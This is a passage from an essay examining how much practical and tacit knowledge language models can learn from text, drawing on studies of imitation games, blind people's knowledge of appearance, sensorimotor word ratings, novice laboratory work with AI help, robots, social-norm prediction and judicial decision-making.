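Collins and Thorne also make a stronger claim, that models fail as soon as people ask new kinds of question that the written record doesn't cover. They compare models to PhD students who can search the literature but can't do original thinking. In November 2026, AI systems answered several open questions in mathematics, which tests their claim about original thought.

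One of these questions concerned polytopes, shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the number of edges on the shortest route between the two corners that are farthest apart. For a cube it is 3. The original Hirsch conjecture held that a polytope with *n* sides in *d* dimensions has a diameter of at most *n* − *d*, or 6 − 3 = 3 for a cube. Francisco Santos disproved it in 2010, but his counterexample exceeded the limit by only 5%. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture allowed a much looser limit, any fixed polynomial in *n* and *d*, such as *n*²*d*. The question matters for the simplex method, a common way of finding the best plan under many constraints, because the textbook version moves from corner to corner along the edges.

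Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an open online project in 2010 to prove or disprove the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. In July 2026 Black and Xue (2026), in *Any Proof of Polynomial Hirsch Must be Completely Incoherent*, were still working on a related question about a special class of paths. Some specialists expected the conjecture to be true and others expected it to be false, but according to Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, most would not have bet either way. On November 24 OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof, which the proof checker Lean has verified. The same day it published a proof of the sunflower conjecture, a problem about collections of sets and the subject of Kalai's other open project.

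The model can't have found the answer in its corpus, or a consensus among specialists about it, because neither existed. This refutes the idea that models can only retrieve and rearrange existing answers. Collins and Thorne accept that computers may contribute to "hypernormal" science, in which specialists agree so completely on methods that progress takes only time and resources. They might call this part of mathematics hypernormal, since mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof. But they also say that hypernormal science needs no creativity, which is hard to believe of a problem that an open collaboration of mathematicians had failed to solve. If they classified a field as hypernormal only after a model had succeeded in it, no result could count against their view.

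Their argument about access to specialist talk still holds, because the disproof didn't depend on such access. Specialists had already stated the question precisely in print, and a program could check the answer. A physicist deciding whether to read an odd paper has neither advantage. Specialists also had to judge the value of the new results, and they began by discussing them. Kalai learned of the linear programming results from an email by the mathematician Jesús De Loera. Experts then discussed the results by email, and De Loera is planning an online seminar.

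Huiberts thinks the disproof has little practical importance. The smallest polytope it constructs reportedly has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions, and real simplex programs are full of "special tricks and dark floating-point magic" that the textbook version lacks. Some of those tricks are in published code, and companies keep others secret. A model could prove the theorem without knowing any of them. Huiberts posted this assessment within days, so at least some specialist judgement gets into writing quickly.

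### Interactional expertise

Another of Collins's ideas, interactional expertise, complicates his case against language models. The term means fluency in the language of a specialism, acquired through conversation without doing the work. Collins, a sociologist, developed the idea after years among gravitational-wave physicists, when he found himself joining in their technical arguments.

*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reproduces part of one such argument from 2000. Barry Barish, the director of the American detector project LIGO, told Collins that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the level the project needed, so the full 4-kilometre detector would reach its target sensitivity through its extra length alone. Collins asked whether the prototype had used "power recycling", a way of getting more light into the detector. Barish said it hadn't, though the full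 detector would need it. Collins asked whether adding it could introduce new noise. Barish agreed that it could but regarded such noise as a routine engineering problem. Collins could not have built either detector, but with some help from a disaffected LIGO scientist's doubts, he had found a real gap in the argument.

Collins and Evans argue that a community needs both practice and language, because its language develops out of what its members do, but that one person can acquire the community's understanding through its language alone. They limit "understanding" to what someone can show in conversation, and accept that nobody learns to do the work just by talking about it. The boldest version of their thesis is that the most fluent outsider would be indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses only language. They call this a conjecture that may be wrong.

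To test it, they used the imitation game, in which a judge questions a member of a group and someone pretending to be one, without knowing which is which. Collins, who had spent nearly a decade among gravitational-wave physicists, posed as one. According to a 2006 report in *Nature*, seven of the nine judges could not decide and two chose Collins as the physicist. Posing was easier than it would be in a real conversation because the rules excluded mathematical and personal questions, an editor removed obvious signs of style, and the judges had to concentrate on the substance of the answers.

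Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) describes another experiment, in which judges questioned colour-blind people and people with normal colour vision about colour and could not tell them apart. Colour-blind people grow up surrounded by talk about colour, so they have plenty of opportunity to learn how to talk about it. Collins and Evans then tested people who had been blind from a very early age, expecting the thesis to fail, and were surprised when it did not. They admit that the thesis is hard to prove or disprove, because someone who fails may not have had enough conversation, and someone who passes may have learned partly from other experience.

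Researchers have since had language models play the pretender. In *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, Segersven and Arminen (2025) ran a game about rock climbing. The model's answers had the right facts and slang but were unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a model to have trouble passing as a Finn, because there is relatively little Finnish text and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. Each judge questioned another participant and ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, then decided which was human.

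They scored the games with an identification ratio:

(correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided).

A ratio of 1 means that every judgement was correct, and 0 means that correct and wrong judgements were equally common. In 36 games, 17 final judgements were correct, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, which gives a ratio of 1/36, or about 0.03. Judges also made a decision after each question, and the researchers classified these 178 decisions by what the judge had relied on.

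| What the judge relied on | Decisions | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Memories, feelings, tastes and routines | 73 | 0.14 |
| Wording, grammar and slang | 58 | −0.35 |
| Known habits and limits of AI | 24 | 0.29 |
| Physical surroundings and senses | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Judges did worst when they relied on language, mainly because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. The model had evidently learned to write it well enough to mislead them, so its training data must have contained a good deal about how Finns talk informally. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the final ratio runs from about −0.3 to 0.36, so the judges may have been moderately able to spot the model. Sounding like an ordinary Finn also doesn't require knowing what a few dozen physicists think of a new paper.

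### Whether talk is enough without a body

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of artificial intelligence, argued that computers could not be intelligent because they have no bodies. He thought our concept of a chair, for example, depends on having knees that bend and on the way we sit. Lenat, who founded Cyc, replied with the case of Madeleine, a patient described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been almost completely disabled from birth but spoke fluently.

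Collins agreed with Lenat on this point. In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (2004), he argued that a community's language depends on the kind of bodies its members have, but that an individual can learn it without having that kind of body. According to Collins and Evans, Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger objected that Madeleine did have a body, with a front and a back, and that this was what mattered. Collins was more interested in how fluent she had become with so little use of it. Collins and Evans also warn that her case is not reliable evidence for their thesis, because Sacks had other purposes in describing her.

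The imitation games with people can't settle this dispute. Every human player has used a body to move around, or at least to feel, so success may depend on experience they share with the group they imitate. A blind person who talks well about sight knows from touch what it means for one thing to be behind another. A model trained only on text is a better test because it lacks even that bodily experience. The climbing game gives some support to Dreyfus and Selinger. The Finnish game gives them none, but only 14 of the decisions in it relied on physical surroundings or the senses.

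If Collins is right, a model's lack of a body doesn't prevent it from understanding a specialism. He has long held that computers fall short because they can't be raised in a community, and in his work with Thorne he adds that models lack access to the right conversations. Developers may be able to improve that access.

### Recorded conversations as training data

Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages between people who already know each other as a continuation of conversation, so some of what they call talk is already written down. Software can now transcribe lectures, podcasts and meetings, and developers can train models on private messages if they get access. Collins and Thorne think it possible that a model placed among gravitational-wave physicists could pick up understanding from their talk, much as Collins did.

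Collins and Thorne worry that it would be dangerous for developers to add speech to training data indiscriminately. Groups of experts control who takes part in their discussions, and a model trained on everybody's conversations would have no such protection against cranks. This is a good reason to choose recordings carefully, but not a reason to avoid those of a known group of specialists. Collins and Thorne also say that a learner needs experience in the right order. After 45 years among these physicists, Collins still lacked the general apprenticeship in physics that they had completed before they specialised. A model can get the textbooks and worked problems from that apprenticeship, but not the years in a laboratory.

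Transcripts would probably help most with judgements that specialists make by talking, such as whose results to trust and which papers to ignore. They would help less with using apparatus. The leader of the Glasgow team told Collins that when he worked with the Russian visitor, "you hardly needed to exchange words". A recording of that week might contain no mention of how the visitor greased the thread. The team's laboratory notebook would be more useful, because it recorded whose skin supplied the grease for each attempt.

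A model trained on recordings also doesn't take part in the conversations. Collins put arguments to Barish and heard what was wrong with them, whereas a transcript contains replies to other people's mistakes. Those replies still give the model examples of correction, as the tutoring exchanges did, and developers could have specialists question and correct the model in post-training. The model would also need new conversations, because physicists change their minds about which papers are worth reading, and Collins and Evans suggest that an outsider's command of a specialism's language would fade or become distorted without continued contact with practitioners.

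## Bodily skill and perception

People born blind must learn about colour almost entirely from language, because colour can't be heard or felt. Marina Bedny, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, and her colleagues have compared what these people and sighted people know about how things look. The comparison gives some idea of how much of what people learn by sight is also put into words.

### What people blind from birth know about appearance

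In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) gave 20 blind and 20 sighted adults cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or in print. Each person sorted the cards by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers calculated how often people put any two animals in the same pile, and then how well these figures matched. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relation.

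| | Shape | Skin texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind group and sighted group | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| One sighted person and the sighted group, on average | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| One blind person and the sighted group, on average | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| How easily sighted people named their piles | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

The index in the last row rises towards 1 when people use fewer words and agree on them more. Sighted people labelled their colour piles with a word or two, such as "white", but gave long and varied descriptions of shapes. Blind people agreed with sighted people least about colour and most about shape. If they learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have agreed most about colour.

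Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that ostriches are birds can work out that they have feathers and wings. The blind participants' answers fit this account. Asked whether a parrot, an ostrich or a giraffe had the most different shape, 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. More than half said that sharks have scales, as fish do, while most sighted participants said skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily, so inference worked better than sight here. Inference works badly for colour, because white animals such as polar bears, swans and sheep have little else in common.

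Another possible explanation is that people talk about the colours of animals less. Kim and colleagues knew of no evidence for this, but reporting bias gives some reason to expect it. The index measures how easily people describe colours when asked, which may have little to do with how often they do so unasked. In the seventeenth century, the philosopher John Locke suggested that a blind person knows from touch what "round" means but has no experience to connect with "white". Kim and colleagues could not rule out this explanation.

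Language also conveyed broad differences better than fine ones. Both groups ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows in size, but only sighted people consistently ranked bears above cows.

In a later study by Bedny's group, only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, compared with all of the sighted ones. But according to the US National Eye Institute (2021), the blind participants understood that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. They also knew that two stop signs are more likely to match in colour than two cars. Barratt, summarising the study for the British Psychological Society, adds that they drew similar conclusions about objects they had never come across. It seems people can learn from language how colour works even if they miss an arbitrary fact about it.

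Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, tested this kind of understanding by asking blind and sighted people how many colours each of 60 objects would have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual. Blind people's estimates correlated with sighted people's at 0.59, compared with 0.72 between two sighted groups. Blind and sighted people both gave more colours to objects that benefit from being colourful. One blind participant explained that colours attract a child's attention, while a sighted participant mentioned the fairy-tale books at home.

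A text can therefore teach a reader about appearance without describing it, as long as the reader learns what things are for and how they are related. But blind adults' knowledge of shape and texture may come as much from touch as from language, since they have also handled fur, feathers and many round objects. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* describes an experiment in which people acted out words in silence. Blind people produced gestures about as often as sighted people for objects they could handle, such as a banana they might peel, but less often for animals.

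### How models rate the senses and the body

Models trained only on text get no such help from touch. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues compared four models' ratings of English words with those of thousands of people. Seven rating scales covered general qualities, such as how pleasant or concrete a thing is. Six measured how strongly people experience it through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body, and five measured how much they experience it through actions of the hands, feet, mouth, head or torso. The sensory and motor comparisons used 4,442 words, and the general ones used about 1,100 more.

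Average human ratings of pleasantness correlated at 0.90 with GPT-3.5's ratings and 0.93 with GPT-4's. GPT-4's correlation with human ratings was 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions of the hand and arm. Because people don't agree perfectly with one another either, Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. The table counts the scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

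| | General (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues describe a steady fall in models' agreement with people from general to sensory to motor features. Their comparison of how models and people arranged the words by similarity supports this less clearly, because both companies' models were weaker on the motor scales but the size of the sensory weakness varied. For OpenAI's two models, agreement was about 0.21 lower on the motor scales than on the general ones, but only about 0.02 lower on the sensory scales. For Google's Gemini and PaLM, it was more than 0.2 lower on both.

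GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, unlike GPT-3.5 and PaLM. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales, including touch, that people's ratings linked to sight. The strength of that link accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement across scales for the OpenAI models and 26% for the Google ones. This suggests that images helped, but each pair of models differed in other ways, and the companies publish few details of their training. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4, so much of GPT-4's lead may have come from something other than images.

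The same uncertainty affects a comparison by Hauptman and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 their task about colourfulness. Its estimates correlated at 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people. When they looked only at differences within each pair of objects, GPT-4 agreed with blind people (0.60) but not significantly with sighted people (0.23). That would make sense if GPT-4 and the blind participants had both learned from language. But Hauptman and colleagues describe their version of GPT-4 as trained only on text, while Xu and colleagues say the available information points to training on text and images.

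Rating words is also a strange task, since hardly anyone has written down how much they experience a flower through their torso. A model may have learned what people do with flowers but not how they would use such a scale. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* by training GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings. The similarity between its arrangement of English words and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Even a version trained only on Dutch sensory ratings improved on English motor ratings, from 0.11 to 0.35.

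A model can't learn from ratings of other words that a shouter uses the mouth, so GPT-4o-mini must already have had much of the information. Before training on ratings, its ratings for sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's. GPT-4o-mini can process images, so it can hardly have lacked information about which things are visible. It more likely misinterpreted the scale. Training on questions and answers instead of ratings helped much less, which also suggests that the model mainly learned how people rate words.

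The low motor scores in the study by Xu and colleagues therefore don't show that text lacks information about the body. But perfect scores wouldn't show bodily skill either. A high rating of "knead" for the hands reflects the fact that bakers use their hands to knead, which anyone can state. A model that gives this rating may still be unable to tell when dough has been kneaded enough.

### Why similarity can survive without the sensation

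Models do better when asked how alike two sensations are. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues had GPT models judge the similarity of pairs of colours, pitches, tastes, consonants, loudnesses and timbres (the quality that distinguishes a violin from a flute on the same note). The models' judgements correlated significantly with people's in all six. When the team placed colours the models judged similar close together, the colours formed a colour wheel. The pitches formed a spiral, reflecting the way people hear notes an octave apart as closely related.

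An octave contains 12 semitones, the smallest steps on a piano. In a simple version of the spiral, each octave makes one full turn and also rises a little, so the distance between two notes *n* semitones apart is

*d* = √(4 sin²(π*n*/12) + *h*²*n*²),

where *h* is how far the spiral rises with each semitone. If *h* is 0.1, notes one semitone apart are at a distance of 0.53, and notes six semitones apart are at 2.09. Notes a whole octave apart are only 1.2 apart, because the spiral has come round again.

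A learner could work out this pattern without hearing anything. Musicians give notes an octave apart the same letter, and people say that a man and a child singing an octave apart are singing the same tune. Writers call orange a warm colour like red, or complain that they can't tell navy from black. Such remarks compare sensations without having to convey them. With enough comparisons, a learner can arrange all the colours or pitches correctly, much as GPT-3.5 identified an unnamed city from its distances to others.

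The arrangement doesn't determine the sensations themselves. If someone had always experienced every colour as its opposite on the colour wheel, their judgements of similarity could be the same as everyone else's, and nobody could tell from what they wrote.

People blind from birth also seem to learn similarities from language. According to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, blind and sighted adults give almost identical judgements of how similar visual words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" are in meaning. However, *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that the two groups disagreed more about birds and mammals than about places. Sighted people probably compare a crow with a dove partly by how they look.

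Marjieh and colleagues call their results a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains, because a better learner might find more. This argument is sound for a model trained only on text, but it applies less clearly to GPT-4 or to cases where the label itself carries information. For example, the team identified colours by hex codes, which specify the amounts of red, green and blue light, so a model could calculate some similarities from the codes alone.

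Perceptual skill also requires sensory input. A piano tuner has to hear that a string is slightly flat, and can't work this out from knowing how the notes are related. If an electronic tuner displays the string's frequency as a number, a model that works only with text could help, but no such meter exists for whether dough feels ready.

### Laboratory questions and laboratory work

Laboratory biology also involves judging by eye and working with the hands, and models do very well on written tests of it. One of these, the Virology Capabilities Test, includes difficult questions about troubleshooting experiments. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models and found that OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as well as experts on the test's text-only questions. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that o3 beat 94% of virologists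 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models help beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had a goal for each of five tasks but no instructions or teacher, and could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used a model.

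Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). People with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The most promising difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference.

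The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of people to finish without models and 40% with them, far more than did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Combining all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through the intermediate steps. Even so, the benefit was much smaller than one might have expected from the written tests.

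One possible explanation is that text lacks the skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey some techniques better than text. However, they had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, and more than half of the group without models managed it. Oakeshott thought such knowledge passes only through apprenticeship, but these people had no master. They had text, videos and the chance to practise and see whether their attempts worked.

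The trial tested whether a model adds to what beginners can find and work out for themselves. Both groups had the internet, and therefore a great deal of text, so the trial can't directly test whether text contains laboratory skill.

A model might instead have the relevant knowledge but be unable to pass it on in words. A beginner may not notice a crucial detail and so leave it out of a question to the model, whereas an expert who writes a troubleshooting question has already noticed what matters and described it in the right terms. The model can't see the laboratory directly, and although participants could upload photographs, 40% of those with models never did. Some advice may also be correct but too vague for a beginner, as "fold in the egg whites" is for someone who has never done it.

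The beginners may also have used the models badly. They had only four hours of training, and some hardly used the models. In the group with model access, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. This is weak evidence against poor use as an explanation, because people who are struggling may ask for more help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) provides better evidence. It reports that access to models raised beginners' accuracy on written and coding problems in biology from about 5% to over 17%. Beginners can evidently get useful answers from a model when someone else has written the question. In a laboratory they also have to work out what to ask, and they may not recognise a wrong answer.

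On one of the core tasks, the models often made mistakes in analysis that had nothing to do with manual skill, and their users chose the right materials no more often than the other group did. So part of the shortfall came from ordinary errors in written work, which newer models may well avoid.

The second explanation, together with some clumsy use of the models, seems to fit best, but the trial wasn't designed to separate the possible causes. A third group of beginners who could text a human expert would help. If they did no better than the beginners with models, the difficulty would probably lie in guiding unfamiliar work through written messages. If they did much better, the models' knowledge or way of giving advice would be a more likely cause. A fourth group with the same expert beside them would show how much beginners lose when the expert can't see the work or demonstrate it.

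### Language models and robots

A model can also direct a robot instead of a beginner. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that success depends heavily on how the model is connected to the robot. Models mostly failed when they had to move the robot's joints themselves. They could complete real tasks when they supervised a separate controller that had already learned how to move, but then much of the bodily skill belonged to the controller.

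Speed is another obstacle. *Robot-Use Agents* points out that language models think slowly and that internet connections add to the delay between commands. A robot may fall over before the model works out the right correction, like Collins's cyclist with the equations for balance.

Robots usually learn manual tasks from demonstrations. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's creator explains that a person remotely operates the robot through a task hundreds of times, and a model then trains on the recordings. He had expected robots to need a sense of force to insert a key or spread peanut butter, but they learned both tasks from cameras and more demonstrations. Like the written record of a chess game, these recordings show what a skilled operator did in each situation without stating any rules. People don't produce such records when they write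 about manual tasks.

Anthropic nevertheless found that newer language models were much better at adjusting their strategies and at turning what they perceived into suitable actions, although they still needed a pretrained controller to run a humanoid robot. These models also work with images, so their progress isn't evidence of what text alone can teach. To test that, researchers would need to train a model only on text, give it the robot's position and surroundings as written numbers, and have it run the robot without help from a controller that has already learned to move.

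## Social norms, moral habit and legal judgement

Oakeshott used cookery, where trusting a recipe too much spoils a dinner, mainly as an illustration. He was more concerned with how people treat one another, in private life and in politics, because he thought mistaking an abridgment of a practice for the whole practice does the most harm there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view as being that politicians who put rules in place of judgement can cause disasters.

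Oakeshott's "The Tower of Babel" (1948) describes two forms of moral life. In one, morality is "a habit of affection and behaviour". People act as their upbringing has taught them to, without consulting a principle, as when a host notices that a guest is uncomfortable and changes the subject. In the other, people first settle on an ideal and put it into words, then try to apply it to each case. Oakeshott thought every real morality mixes the two. He preferred a mixture in which habit dominates, because people who live mainly by ideals tend to hesitate when they should act, or to pursue one ideal at the expense of the rest.

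He held that people acquire moral habits as they acquire their native language, by living among others who have them. No child starts learning to speak on a particular day or learns from a grammar book. Someone may later extract rules from the child's speech, but the child didn't learn to speak by learning those rules.

Comparing manners to grammar can support either side of the argument about whether text contains practical know-how. Language models learn grammar from usage, including rules that people rarely state, so if people learn manners the same way, models might learn them from usage too. But any text is a direct sample of language, while most conduct happens off the page. A novelist's sentence about a guest who talked all through a funeral only describes bad manners. When people apologise, complain, console each other or quarrel on forums, though, the text contains the behaviour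 itself, often with other people's reactions to it.

### Attitudes in word statistics

An early sign that text carries unstated attitudes came in 2017 from Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan. They studied word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to words so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The program had processed about 840 billion words of web text. For each word *w*, they calculated

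*s*(*w*) = (average similarity of *w* to pleasant words) − (average similarity of *w* to unpleasant words).

If "daisy" had an average similarity of 0.30 to words like "love" and "peace" and 0.20 to words like "filth" and "murder", its score would be the difference, 0.10. Flowers scored higher than insects, and musical instruments higher than weapons. Names common among white Americans also scored higher than names common among black Americans. Psychologists had found the same preferences by timing how quickly people sort such words. The vectors also reflected facts about society. The more closely they linked an occupation with women, the higher the percentage of women among its American workers tended to be, with a correlation of 0.90.

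Few people write that insects are unpleasant, but many write about swatting them, and the program could learn the association from those sentences alone. It picked up racial prejudice in the same way. This supports the trace view, and also the warning that a practice can pass on bad habits as reliably as good ones. Knowing how to behave depends on the situation, and takes much more than an association between two words.

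### Predicting what people find appropriate

Laughing is fine at a party but usually wrong at a funeral. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models have learned such distinctions, using ratings that 555 Americans gave in January 2023. Combining 37 behaviours, such as crying, spitting and doing a jigsaw puzzle, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, produced 555 scenarios. Each person rated 50 of them from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

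The researchers asked four models to estimate the average rating for each scenario, and took the mean of five answers. They then calculated how far each model's estimates and each person's own ratings were from the true averages. GPT-4.5 was off by 0.68 points on average, closer than any of the 555 people. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.76, GPT-5 by 0.81 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 0.87, each closer than at least 98% of the people. People could give only whole numbers, which put them at a slight disadvantage, but when the researchers rounded the models' estimates too, GPT-4.5 still did better than 553 people and the weakest model did better than 96%.

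Some of these norms appear in etiquette guides, but few guides would cover doing a jigsaw puzzle on a bus. The scenarios extend a 1974 study, so a model may have seen some older ratings, though not for taking a selfie or working on a laptop. The models probably worked out many of their answers from scattered evidence about buses, puzzles and what annoys people.

Strimling and colleagues conclude that models can learn norms from language alone. That goes a little too far, because these models can also process images, and their developers had post-trained them using people's ratings of their answers. The comparison with individual people also favours the models, because the people were not asked to predict the average rating. Suppose three people rate a behaviour 2, 5 and 8, for an average of 5. A model that estimates 4 is off by 1, while two of the three people are off by 3, even though all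 three may know what most people think. Strimling and colleagues reply that people rating how appropriate something is are mostly reporting their sense of a shared standard rather than a personal taste. This is partly true, but it would be fairer to ask people to predict the average too, as the researchers suggest.

The models' mistakes are informative because models from different companies often made the same ones. For five of the ten scenarios on which GPT-4.5 did worst, the table gives people's average rating and how far above or below it each model's estimate was.

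| | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiss at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Drink water at a job interview | 5.39 | +2.46 | +2.89 | +1.46 | +1.96 |
| Mumble at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Read in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Wave to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |

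Across all 555 scenarios, the errors of any two models correlated at between 0.29 and 0.60. Strimling and colleagues offer some tentative explanations. Films and novels may often show people kissing in cinemas but rarely show the people nearby being annoyed, which would be reporting bias. "Mumble" is usually a criticism, but in a cinema it may be the most considerate way to talk. People who thought of reading in church probably had hymns and scripture in mind, while three of the models gave ratings that would better fit reading a paperback. If the models share these errors because they trained on much the same text, combining their answers won't remove them.

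Even a perfect score on this test would leave out much of what a well-mannered person does, because somebody has already described each scenario and picked out the feature that matters. A person at a real job interview has to notice that the interviewer's remark was a joke, and laugh for about the right length of time. Collins and Thorne distinguish a salute, which a person can perform again by repeating the same movements, from a greeting, which has to change with the circumstances. Someone who repeats exactly the same greeting in a different setting may seem hostile, mad or foreign. An average rating for "wave to a friend" is little help in adapting a greeting to its setting. Behaving well can also mean going against the average, for example by speaking up when everyone else at the table is politely ignoring an insult.

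### Norms in ninety societies

People write more about the United States than about almost any other society, so American norms are an easy test. A later study, *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026), used a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, covering 15 behaviours in each of 10 situations. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating in each society.

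The models underestimated the differences between societies. On average, the spread of their estimates across societies was 43% to 49% of the spread in the survey. Their estimates were also a poor guide to which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. For each scenario, the team calculated the correlation across societies between a model's estimates and the survey averages. The mean correlation was only 0.23 to 0.33, or 0.26 to 0.40 after correcting for random error.

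Results varied with the behaviour. GPT-5's average correlation was 0.62 for kissing on the mouth and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. All the models did better on behaviours that survey respondents tended to call vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences in such behaviours. Guidebooks warn tourists about kissing in the street but rarely mention where reading a newspaper is acceptable. If this explanation is right, models capture differences between societies largely where somebody has stated them, which fits the residue view better than the American results do. With only 15 behaviours, though, the pattern could have another cause.

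Models might do better in the local language, since Turks writing in Turkish presumably reveal more about Turkish manners than foreigners do. The team repeated part of the test for 16 societies in the language of the original survey. This removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall in spread, depending on the model, but every model still underestimated the differences between societies. Algerians and Saudis had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the difference between their answers in either English or Arabic. When the team left out the name of the society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. For the fourth, the United States was the second closest.

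The survey is an imperfect measure because about 70% of the participants were students and the samples weren't representative. That probably doesn't explain the result, since asking GPT-5 specifically about university students barely improved its correlations. Eriksson and colleagues also point out that the models may contain more knowledge than these questions drew out. Similarly, when a model rated words on sensory qualities, some of its poor performance came from applying the scale incorrectly.

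Some customs are hard to learn from text because few people have written about them. Deepak Varuvel Dennison, a researcher at Cornell University, argued in a 2025 essay that the web leaves out much of what communities pass on by speech and demonstration, such as herbal medicine and local ways of building. Languages are also very unevenly represented. Hundreds of millions of people speak Hindi, but it makes up only about 0.2% of Common Crawl, a collection of web pages that many developers train on. A model that favours its most probable answers will then make rare customs even rarer in its output, as low temperatures did with unusual chess moves.

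This loss differs from the one that concerned Oakeshott, who thought that practitioners could never fully state what they know. A village's rules about who eats first may be easy for any resident to explain to a visitor. They are missing from the corpus because no visitor has asked and then published the answer, which makes them closer to Collins's relational tacit knowledge. Recording more of these rules would help, provided the community wants outsiders to know them.

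### Judges who depart from the official account

In the examples so far, people's stated norms and their behaviour mostly agree. A learner faces a harder test when people say they follow one rule but do something else. Judges may do this. Legal formalists hold that judges decide cases by applying the law, while legal realists hold that a judge's sense of fairness and sympathy for the parties also matter. Even a rule as simple as "no vehicles in the park" requires some judgement, since somebody has to decide whether it covers an ambulance or a child's pedal car.

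Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 31 American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at an international war crimes tribunal. The experiment had four versions. The precedent (an earlier decision on the same legal point) either supported or opposed the lower court's ruling, and the defendant came across as either sympathetic or unsympathetic, though his character was legally irrelevant. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character.

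The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which the judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45% between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy and didn't mention what the defendant was like. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, compared these results with those of 91 students at elite law schools, whose decisions depended on the precedent and not on the defendant.

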